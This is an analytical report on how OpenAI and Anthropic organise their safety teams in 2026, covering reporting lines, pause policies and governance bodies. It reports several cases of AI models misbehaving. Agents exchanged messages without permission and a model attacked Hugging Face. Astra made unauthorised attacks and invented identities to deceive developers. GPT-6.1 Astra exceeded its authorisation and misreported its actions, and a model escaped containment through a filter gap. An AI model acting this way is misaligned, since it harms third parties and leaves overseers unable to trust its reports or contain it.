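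| Known output | Talks and meetings with outside groups | A security paper and public talks | A blog |
| Known power over launches | None | None | None |

Ball also negotiated the right, which Miles Brundage had lacked, to publish in his newsletter, on X and in his coming book without OpenAI's approval. He would not have taken the job otherwise, but he accepts limits on what he can say about lawsuits and confidential plans. On 20 August he launched a blog for the team, and Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, says that its posts give their writers' views and not necessarily the company's. This gives the writers more freedom and lets OpenAI disown an awkward conclusion without suppressing it. The first real test will come when a less well-known member of the team wants to publish such a conclusion.

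### What a corporate futurist can achieve

The best-known precedent is scenario planning at the oil company Shell, which Pierre Wack led in the early 1970s and described in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985). His team's first scenarios had little effect because they only put numbers on uncertainties that managers already knew about. For the next round, in 1972, he started from the managers' belief that oil would stay cheap and plentiful, and showed them that this would take three miracles at once. Oil companies would have to find enormous new reserves, producing countries would have to pump as much as their customers wanted even against their own interests, and no war or accident could interrupt supply. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74. In the usual account, Shell adapted sooner than its rivals because its managers had already thought through such a shock.

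Wack had no veto over investments. If the story is right, he succeeded because the managing directors listened to him and faced large decisions that would take years to carry out. Intel had a similar reason to employ a futurist. Brian David Johnson, who held the job until 2016, looked ten to fifteen years ahead because a new chip takes years to design and bring to market. An AI lab now releases models every few weeks, and essays about the 2030s will rarely be relevant to the next release. Such essays could matter more for decisions about data centres, laws or the company's structure, which are slow to make and hard to undo.

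The Shell story is a single case, told afterwards by people who took part in it. Writers on strategy repeat it because the scenarios turned out well, while companies seldom publish accounts of scenarios that misled them. Researchers would have to compare many firms to learn whether foresight usually helps companies.

René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum tried to do this in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (2018). They assessed fewer than a hundred large companies in 2008 and looked at their results in 2015. They estimated how much foresight each company needed, given how complex and changeable its business was, and compared this with the quality of its actual practice. Firms whose practice matched their need were classed as "vigilant", those that did too little as "vulnerable" or "in danger", and those that did too much as "neurotic". The vigilant firms were 33% more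 profitable than the average, and their market value growth was 200% higher. For example, if the average firm had a profit margin of 12% and market value growth of 20%, a vigilant firm would have a margin of about 16% and growth of 60%.

The seven-year gap is a strength of the study, because profits in 2015 cannot have caused good foresight in 2008. But a third factor, such as good management, could have caused both. Suppose that foresight has no effect on profit, and that 40 of 100 firms are well run and earn 20%, while the other 60 earn 10%. Good managers are more likely to pay for foresight, so 30 of the well-run firms have it and only 10 of the others do. The firms with foresight will then earn an average of 17.5%, which is 25% more than the 14% average for all 100 firms. Another problem is that companies that went bankrupt or were bought before 2015 may be missing from the final comparison.

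Even if the whole effect is real, it is weak evidence about what one person with a futurist title can achieve. Rohrbeck and Kum assessed how an entire company gathers information, which methods and people it uses, and whether its culture lets information about change spread. A firm could employ an excellent futurist and still score badly. They also measured success in profit and market value, whereas Achiam wanted AGI to benefit everyone. A futurist who persuaded OpenAI to give up a profitable but harmful product would count as a failure by their measure.

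### Freedom or loss of influence

The new title arguably suited Achiam. His focus had shifted over the years from technical safety to which risks society is willing to accept, and he had already worked on international security as head of Mission Alignment. As chief futurist he no longer had to manage a team or explain the mission to new employees. He could read widely, talk to experts and write, which he clearly enjoyed.

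However, he lost almost all of his staff. Two people who also want to publish every fortnight cannot follow several debates inside a company at once, the way a group of seven can. His direct line to Altman is documented only for the first job. The focus of his job description also shifted from whether the company had got its "pieces (and culture) right" to the wider world, and a critic could say that OpenAI had turned his attention away from itself. He stayed for less than six months, and the company did not hurry to replace him.

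Achiam's smaller staff and narrower remit inside OpenAI are evidence that he lost influence when he became chief futurist, even though he never had the veto some imagined. How much he lost depends on whether Altman kept asking for his advice, as Shell's directors did with Wack. If Altman did, Achiam may have had as much effect as he had as head of Mission Alignment, when he also relied mostly on persuasion. If Altman stopped, Achiam's extra time to think was of little use to the company, however good his essays were. Neither man has said whether Altman kept asking.

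## Putting safety teams under the head of research

Joshua Achiam's influence as chief futurist depended on whether Sam Altman asked for his advice. OpenAI's safety teams have a more regular route to the people who decide on launches, because they can take a problem to their manager, who can take it further up. In July 2026, the month Achiam left, OpenAI changed that route by putting the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, replacing Johannes Heidecke, who was leaving.

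Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and had run safety systems since 2024, when Lilian Weng left to help found another AI company. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that he left after the reorganisation. He may have left because of it, but the reports do not give his reasons.

### The reporting line

| | Before July 2026 | After the merger |
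|---|---|---|
| Head of safety systems | Heidecke | Jain |
| That person's manager | Unclear | Glaese |
| Glaese's job | Vice president of research and head of alignment | Vice president of research and safety |
| Glaese's manager | Unclear | Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| Chen's manager | Altman, under his 2024 arrangement | Presumably still Altman |

The link between Glaese and Chen comes from *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report*, in a commentator's newsletter called aidatumpoint, but it is consistent with Chen having announced the change. The gap in the "before" column is a bigger problem, because critics of the merger compare it with a safety team that reports separately from research, and it is not clear that Heidecke's team ever did.

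Jain's new manager, Glaese, had led alignment and so specialises in a closely related subject. The merger combined two kinds of safety work as well as joining safety to research. The conflict of interest that worries critics is greater for Chen, who is one level up. Because safety systems kept its own head, the merger is a smaller change than dispersing the team's members among the groups that train models.

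In July, The Next Web reported that OpenAI was looking for a permanent replacement for Heidecke. By the end of September, Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, and other journalists were calling Jain head of safety systems, without the word "interim". That is the best description of her present title, but OpenAI may have confirmed her in the post or reporters may just have dropped the word. The difference matters a little, because an acting head who hopes to keep the job has a reason not to quarrel with the manager who may decide on the appointment.

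### Chen's reasons

In his memo to staff, Chen explained the merger by saying that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". This is a real difficulty. When a lab releases a model every few weeks instead of every six months, its safety staff can no longer finish with one before they start on the next. They must test a new model, fix the last one and advise on the training of another, all at once. Someone has to decide which job comes first, and a single manager can do that faster than two who have to negotiate.

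However, OpenAI chose its own release schedule and could also have reduced the coordination problem by releasing fewer models. Chen treated the speed as something the safety teams had to adapt to.

He also wanted safety work to play an earlier and more direct part in decisions about models, products and launches. The Next Web reports that he wrote this in his note to employees, while PYMNTS reports that he said it in a statement to Wired. If PYMNTS is right, he spoke mainly about coordination to staff and mainly about safety's influence on decisions to the public, though the two aims are compatible.

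Gizmodo suggested that the change could be read generously as a sign that an immature industry keeps discovering it needs safety checks at different points. It also suggested that OpenAI might be cutting back its procedures to ship products faster, but acknowledged that there was no direct evidence for that.

### Does closeness help?

The argument for embedded work is that people who work beside engineers see problems sooner. A safety researcher who follows a training run may notice that a model has begun to cheat on its tasks while there is still time to change what the training rewards. OpenAI's experience gives this some support. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a team inside the company saw AI agents exchanging messages without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know what the team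 had seen. This happened before the merger became public and is the kind of coordination failure Chen described.

But one team was already close enough to notice the messages. It apparently did not recognise how serious they were, or could not get the warning to the right people. Staff who see odd behaviour every day can also get used to it, whereas an outsider may question it. In this case the warning had to reach the people handling a security incident, but the July merger joined safety to research.

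Supporters of embedded work also argue that separate teams hear about a model too late. Once a model is finished, a safety team can add filters, restrict who may use it or ask for a delay. These are all more awkward than changing the training, and a request made in the last week will annoy people who have planned for the launch. If a team becomes known for late objections, colleagues may tell it even less.

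A company can solve this problem without giving both groups the same boss. Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, the Preparedness team had its own head but still had to test models during training whenever effective compute more than doubled. OpenAI is now considering a similar rule. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documents should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power use. A separate safety team could write or review such a document as early as an embedded one could.

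The third part of the supporters' argument is about influence. Superalignment is a good example, because it depended on executives with other priorities for its computing power. When the head of research is also responsible for safety, that person controls the chips, the staff and the training plan. If Glaese decides to run a safety experiment before another capabilities experiment, she may not need to ask anyone outside her own organisation.

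Glaese's organisation also has to deliver models, which can conflict with safety work. OpenAI does not publish how it judges Glaese or Chen, but a head of research normally answers for how good the models are and whether they are ready on time. When safety staff ask for a delay, the head of research has to weigh their evidence against a personal target. This can distort decisions even if everyone is honest, because test results are often ambiguous and it is easy to accept the interpretation that lets the launch go ahead. Safety staff may also stop making the kinds of requests they have learned will fail.

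A separate reporting line would not remove this conflict, because the chief executive also wants to launch models, but it would change who hears about disagreements. If the heads of safety and research both report to Altman, a dispute between them has to reach him before anyone can settle it. With both groups under Chen, Chen can settle it himself, and Altman may never learn about it. That loss of information seems a more serious problem with the merger than the conflict of interest, which exists at every level of a company that sells AI.

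### One request for a delay

Suppose a lab plans to release a model in ten days, and a safety tester finds that during long tasks the model sometimes reports skipped steps as finished. Fixing this would take three more weeks of training. The table shows how a request for this training would be handled at two simplified companies, one with a separate safety team and one with safety under research.

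| Stage | Safety head reports to chief executive | Safety head reports to research |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Probably after training, when the team receives the model | Possibly weeks earlier, while training is under way |
| First manager to weigh the delay against the schedule | Chief executive | A research executive |
| What the chief executive hears | Two executives who disagree | One recommendation, perhaps with the disagreement left out |
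| How the request can fail | The chief executive rejects it | A research executive rejects it, or keeps asking for more evidence until launch day |
| Where the tester can still turn | The board's committee | The chief executive or the board's committee, over the heads of several managers |

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group would be another route in either structure if the problem fell under the Preparedness Framework. But the framework has no threshold for a model that misreports its work. The group would consider that behaviour mainly when assessing safeguards for a model that was already dangerous for another reason, such as its ability to hack.

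In the embedded company, the tester might never need to ask for a delay, because if the fault appears during training, the researchers can correct it before anyone has set a launch date. The choice between the structures therefore depends partly on how many problems embedding catches early and how many late warnings it loses.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose each company has ten serious problems a year. The separate team catches two early, and the researchers fix them. For the other eight, the team asks for a delay. All eight requests reach the chief executive, who grants four. The company fixes six problems and releases models with the other four.

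In the embedded company, research managers stop half of the late requests before they reach the chief executive, who again grants half of the rest, so only a quarter succeed. If the team catches six of the ten problems early, one of the remaining four gets fixed on average, for a total of seven, and the merger has made the models safer. If it catches only three early, the total falls to 4.75. The embedded team has to catch at least five early to do better than the separate one.

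Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real figures. The calculation also counts all problems equally, although those that remain until the last week may be the hardest to see and the most dangerous. A company could do well by this measure and still miss the most dangerous problem.

### Risk officers in banks

Banks have faced a similar question for longer, because the people who make loans and trades earn money from business that a risk officer may want to stop. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, 2013) scored about seventy of the largest listed American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management from 1995 to 2010. The index included whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how active and experienced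 the board's risk committee was.

The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares during the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about a dozen days. Banks with a higher index had lower tail risk the following year. Those that scored well before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and better share returns during it.

Cautious banks may both hire strong risk officers and avoid risky loans, in which case the officers would deserve little of the credit for the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any caution that never changes. This comparison cannot rule out that a new chief executive strengthened risk management and reduced lending at the same time.

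Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid examined reporting lines more directly in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012). They compared up to 372 American banks by whether the chief risk officer reported directly to the board or to the chief executive or someone else. During the crisis of 2007 and 2008, banks whose risk officer reported to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity. Common signs of good governance, such as an independent board, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance. The comparison covers a single crisis and is also open to the objection that the banks differed in other ways.

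These findings count against putting a head of safety three levels below the chief executive. They do not show that OpenAI's earlier structure was better, because there is no evidence that Heidecke reported to the board. If the banking results apply to AI labs at all, they favour the more radical step of having the head of safety report directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

The comparison has other limits. A bank can express most of its risks in money and check its estimates against years of past losses, while a lab is often testing for behaviour it has never seen. Both banking studies also measured results largely by how shareholders fared. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people with no connection to the company that made it, so the company could make excellent returns for years while taking risks that its share price doesn't reflect.

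Other banking evidence points the other way. In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), the sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin studied more than 150 large American banks over a similar period and found that banks increased their use of new and risky derivatives after appointing a chief risk officer. One of their explanations is that other managers watched their own risks less carefully once an expert had that job. That explanation supports what advocates of embedded work often argue, that a specialist department can let everyone else stop worrying. The finding is compatible with the other two studies, since creating a post is different from giving its holder high rank and access to the board.

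### The Columbia accident

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing shortly after launch. NASA's engineers saw the strike on film the next day and tried three times to get better images of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests and cancelled one that was already under way.

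In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave as much weight to NASA's organisation as to the foam. Foam had fallen off on many earlier flights without disaster, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. The engineers found that they had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when the normal rule was to prove it was safe. The chair of the mission's management team was also due to help run the next launch, which a serious investigation of the foam could have delayed.

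NASA's safety staff attended the relevant meetings, but according to the board they went along with the analysis instead of challenging it independently. This counts against the claim that safety staff gain influence by attending meetings. The shuttle programme also paid for much of its own safety work, so the people who were supposed to question it depended on it for money.

The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and alone could grant exceptions to them. It would also independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost".

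An AI lab would find parts of this hard to copy. An authority that controls exceptions needs clear rules. The shuttle had detailed written standards and flew a few times a year, while OpenAI is still working out what a safety case for a training run should contain. However, a lab can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, whereas NASA could not call back a shuttle during launch. This makes some mistakes less serious for a lab, but withdrawing a model does not help if it has already attacked another company.

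The conflict between safety and schedule carries over to AI labs much better, because it does not depend on the technology. NASA's current rules address it by placing people with technical authority on projects, where they work with the engineers every day, while funding them separately and giving them their own route to senior officials. Similarly, a lab's safety staff could join training teams from the start while the board, or an executive other than the head of research, decided their budgets and promotions. Chen's argument that safety should come in earlier is a good reason to move safety staff closer to the work, but it does not show that they need to report to the head of research.

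### The August slowdown

The new structure faced a serious test within weeks, when OpenAI slowed its training after the Hugging Face attack and the first signs that Astra might be Critical for hacking. This appears to be what critics expected a research-led company not to do. Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters, called the slowdown unusual for a company that had greatly sped up its vetting of models.

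OpenAI did not say who ordered the slowdown. In its 7 August announcement, it said only that the evidence had "led us to conclude" that the Critical level was possible. Under the Preparedness Framework, the decision belonged to Altman or someone he had chosen. Altman defended the slowdown in public, and ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) quotes his promise that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" while the industry worked out common standards. He also told TIME that safety mattered more than "any company's momentum", according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*. These statements suggest that he supported the slowdown, but they don't show whether Jain or Glaese asked for it, or whether anyone in research resisted.

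OpenAI would have been under pressure to slow down whoever its safety teams reported to. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. The company had also told the White House about its plans, and the Hugging Face attack was public knowledge. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in its 1 September account it said it had paused training after that incident to strengthen its systems. If the attack was the main cause, the pause is weak evidence about management structure, because almost any company would slow down after its software had broken into another firm's computers.

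OpenAI's handling of the pause is more informative. Straight after the incident, it stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. When it moved work into more secure environments, it gave priority to safety and alignment research. On 28 August, up to six weeks after discovering the attack, OpenAI restarted the large run it had put on hold. Superalignment's researchers had complained of a shortage of computing power, but in August 2026 safety researchers had priority in at least one case, as supporters of a shared manager would predict.

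OpenAI also reported that the pause came at great cost and delayed its research. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is little for a company of OpenAI's size, but the weeks of lost training time were probably worth far more, so it would be unfair to dismiss the slowdown as a gesture.

The merger is harder to credit for this, partly because the new organisation was not settled. In mid-August, Axios cited a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in a messy reorganisation. Some of the staff who were supposed to benefit from clearer management may not have known who their manager would be.

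Shortly before releasing Astra in early September, OpenAI described it as its most aligned model yet. Later that month the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in its simulations, and had done so more often than OpenAI's earlier models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) lists examples such as inventing identities to deceive software developers. Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in real use, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

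Both assessments can be accurate, because OpenAI concentrated on whether Astra obeyed explicit restrictions, while the institute gave it situations in which it could choose to attack. Still, independent testers found a serious fault in a model that the merged organisation had approved a few weeks earlier, which suggests that outsiders sometimes notice what colleagues miss, even when those colleagues are involved from an early stage.

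On 20 September, about ten weeks after the merger, another research model escaped from a restricted training environment. It had found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a machine can look up. OpenAI's emergency means of stopping the model also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), and the company again paused training of its most powerful models. Bringing safety closer to research had not yet prevented the kind of incident that August's changes were supposed to stop. This does not refute Chen's argument, because containment is largely a matter for security engineers.

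### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model would handle more complex tasks with less human help in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model.

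*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports Jain's explanation that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately. Together these faults are especially bad in a model that works alone, because a user couldn't rely on its reports to find out that it had exceeded its instructions.

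The cancelled launch is better evidence for the new structure than the August slowdown. A safety team under research management produced unwelcome results, and OpenAI acted on them at a commercial cost. No comparable public attack by this model had forced it to act, although the escape of 20 September may have made everyone more cautious. The announcement came the day before DevDay, its conference for software developers, and some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic. As Jackson points out, investors had also been reacting badly to news about unsafe models, so OpenAI is unlikely to have cancelled the launch for publicity.

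Even here, we don't know who made the decision. Jain spoke to the press, but as head of safety systems she has no formal power to refuse a release. She may have recommended the cancellation and persuaded Glaese, Chen and Altman in turn. Altman may equally have decided after seeing the scores, or Chen may have thought the model too poor to be worth defending. A model that misreports its work is also a bad product, so safety and research staff may both have wanted to cancel it. A dangerous model that customers loved would be a harder test of the structure.

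Critics feared that safety staff under research would be unable to stop a launch, and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 is a clear counterexample. Chen had promised something different, that safety would shape models earlier. This was supposed to make late cancellations less common. If it had worked here, researchers would have corrected the deception during training and OpenAI would have had a model to release in October. Instead, the process looked more like a traditional inspection, in which testers examine a nearly finished product and find that it fails. OpenAI has not lost all the work, because it plans to keep the base model and improve the later training.

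Two and a half months may be too short to judge the merger. Much of the training for GPT-6.1 could have happened, or at least been planned, before Glaese's teams had settled into the new arrangement. The public record is also incomplete. Journalists learn about a cancelled launch because people were expecting the model, but nobody announces when a manager refuses a request for delay, which would count against the merger, or when an embedded researcher fixes a fault early in training, which would count in its favour. Not all of OpenAI's safety staff were reassured, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported one resignation within a week.

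OpenAI could settle much of this, without disclosing technical details, by publishing how often safety staff have asked for a delay since July, how high each request went, and who decided it. Even a count would show whether disputes still reach Altman and the board.

The company has instead begun to bring in independent assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They work on site under rules for handling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. This gives them some of the closeness that Chen wanted for safety staff, without making them answer to him. OpenAI still decides whether to release a model.

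## How Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers divide the work

OpenAI's competitors have the same tasks to assign but divide them among teams differently. The companies can be compared on five questions: who does alignment research, who tests models for dangerous capabilities, who studies the effects on society, who speaks for the mission, and who can delay a model. Anthropic has put many of these arrangements in writing.

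### Anthropic's research groups

Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 to lead alignment research. His colleagues design training methods and look for deception and similar faults in models. Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's seven founders, works on interpretability, the study of what a model's internal calculations mean. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out a plan to combine these methods. Staff are to assess the behaviour of its model, Claude, systematically and use interpretability to examine the calculations behind it. They will also test Anthropic's own auditing methods by trying to fool them.

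Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, which works on defences against misuse, resigned on 9 February 2026. In a letter to colleagues that he shared on X, he warned that "the world is in peril" and described how hard it was at Anthropic to "truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He gave no specific reason for leaving, and Entrepreneur did not report that Anthropic had closed his team.

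Fifteen days later Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its original promise to pause. No public evidence links the two events, and the letter is too general to count as testimony about any one decision. The letter does suggest that safety staff at Anthropic feel some of the pressure that Leike complained of at OpenAI.

In March 2026 Anthropic set up the Anthropic Institute under Jack Clark, another founder. Anthropic brought together and expanded three research teams for it:

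- The Frontier Red Team stress-tests models to find the outer limits of what they can do.
- Societal Impacts studies how people use AI.
- Economic Research follows the effect of AI on jobs and the wider economy.

The institute started with about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. It was also beginning to forecast AI progress and study how powerful AI will interact with the legal system.

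Clark became Head of Public Benefit, and the UN telecommunications agency, ITU, still gave him that title in August on its page *Commissioner — Jack Clark*. This is the closest Anthropic has to a mission role, since the title echoes the company's legal purpose. His announced job is to run the institute, tell the public what it learns and listen to people whom AI may harm. Joshua Achiam's brief at OpenAI also covered that company's own culture, but Anthropic announced no such duty for Clark, nor any power over launches.

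Sarah Heck leads Public Policy, a separate team that lobbies for Anthropic's positions on subjects such as export controls and the transparency of AI companies. Tom Cunningham had complained that OpenAI's economists were turning into advocates. Having different people lead the economists and the lobbyists should make that less likely at Anthropic, though both groups still work for a company that sells the technology. Zoë Hitzig, who had resigned from OpenAI over advertising, was one of the institute's first hires. Her job is to connect the economic research with model training.

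The institute is an unusual place to put a red team. OpenAI's testers report to executives who are responsible for delivering models. Clark is not, so he has less reason to play down a bad result, but he may hear about training plans later than a research manager would. It is unclear how much pre-launch testing his staff are responsible for, because the Responsible Scaling Policy assigns risk assessment to "internal subject matter experts" without naming a team.

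### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic makes one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying out the policy. Jared Kaplan, a founder and the chief science officer, took over the post in 2024. Anthropic expects the officer to approve decisions to develop or deploy a model, review major contracts, make sure the safety work has enough resources, handle reports of rule-breaking and interpret unclear passages of the policy.

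The central document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers all the models on public release and some that only the staff use. The company produces it in five steps:

1. Internal experts assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, look for weak reasoning and missing evidence.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for training and release.
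4. They send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the directors.
5. Anthropic publishes a version with sensitive passages removed.

At OpenAI, the chief executive can decide without the Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic's third step requires two people, so on a plain reading either could refuse. But the policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree, and the officer works for a company the chief executive runs. Kaplan is also chief science officer, which gives him the same conflict of interest that critics saw in OpenAI's July merger.

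Anthropic can also launch a model between two reports. If the new model is significantly more capable than those whose risks the company has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model. The five steps apply only to the full reports, so the main check on such a launch is the officer's general duty to approve deployments.

Employees have some ways to get information and raise concerns without relying on the officer. At least 200 of them see the complete Risk Report, though everyone with regular clearance saw it until July 2026. Employees can report a breach anonymously, and at least one recipient must be an executive outside the officer's chain of command. If the complaint concerns the officer, a board member must also receive it. Anthropic also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. These rules would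 have helped the former OpenAI employee who could never find out what OpenAI had promised.

### From a promise to an option

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research institute GovAI, version 3.0 changed the policy substantially in February 2026. Anthropic argued for the change on the grounds that the risk to society depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped alone, it said, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the company that stopped could no longer do safety research on the strongest models.

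The policy now commits Anthropic to a delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. It must then delay until its own protection is at least as good.

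A close race against a careless competitor fits neither description, yet many people would most want someone to slow down in that situation. Anthropic responds that slowing down alone would not help there. Anthropic (2026) made explicit in April that the company can still pause whenever it thinks fit. In most circumstances, executives can therefore now choose whether to delay, whereas the 2023 policy required them to.

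### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders also created a body that can, in principle, replace the people who make these choices. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares with no economic value but the right to elect directors. Its lawyers described the original design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trustees would choose one of five directors at first and three later, and would receive advance notice of certain important actions by the board. By October 2026 the board had seven seats and the Trust filled four, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026).

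The trustees hold no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. Anthropic (2026) stressed this when Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July. The other three trustees are Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

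A fifth seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, had left the Trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Trustees may find it harder to be strict with executives if they can imagine working for them. The company could reassure outsiders by requiring a waiting period before trustees take jobs there.

Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the Trust receives regular briefings, and the board must consult it about changes to the policy. Since April 2026, the trustees have been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic has needed their approval for the reviewers it chooses. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone there. They see almost everything Anthropic removes from the public version.

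The Trust has another power that is close to a veto. Anthropic may argue that its model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose the same danger. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Suppose a new Claude could help a well-funded team design a pathogen. Executives can approve the report themselves if they argue that their safeguards keep that risk low, but they need approval from the board and the Trust if they argue that a competitor's model offers the same help anyway. Executives oversee the writing of the report, so they have some influence over which argument it relies on.

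The power to elect directors is broader but slower, and it depends on the Trust filling its seats. When loops described the board, one of the Trust's four seats was vacant, leaving three directors chosen by the Trust and three by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so he would have won a dispute that split the board along those lines, even though the Trust was entitled to a majority.

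Anthropic's stock market listing in November also gave voting power to a firm owned by its seven founders. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out a plan to issue this firm a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Employees received a separate class of shares with votes on only a few questions.

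Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds support his second point. The filing describes trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the four made a career in AI safety research. They would probably notice if a chief executive misled the board, but they would need an expert to advise them on whether a test for deception was sound. This makes their right to call in outside reviewers more valuable.

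### The delay of November 2026

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, that control over AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". His company, Anthropic, had just shown that it was willing by delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in which Amodei calls the delay proactive and denies that an incident prompted it.

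He did not present it as a policy requirement, and he wrote only that "we" had decided, without naming the people involved. Under the policy, he and the Responsible Scaling Officer would make the decision, and he was the one who announced it. The passage does not mention the Trust or the board.

Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to projects on alignment and related work. A trustee or safety officer could not easily do that, because it requires authority over the teams that build the models. OpenAI's Superalignment researchers had no ally with this authority when they asked for computing power, whereas Anthropic's safety staff had the chief executive's support, at least on this occasion.

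It is harder to say how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Customers lost nothing immediately, since Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale. The company had listed its shares on 19 November in an offering that raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). New shareholders who disliked the delay could sell their shares but had no realistic way to reverse it. The founders' votes, which protected the delay, would equally protect a decision to speed up.

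A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the company's filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from letting in outside evaluators. The six-week delay shows that he was too pessimistic, though it is a modest test. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports, from Amodei's defence of the company in October, that Anthropic had already held back Mythos, one of its most powerful models, for four months. It had also temporarily slowed some work in late summer.

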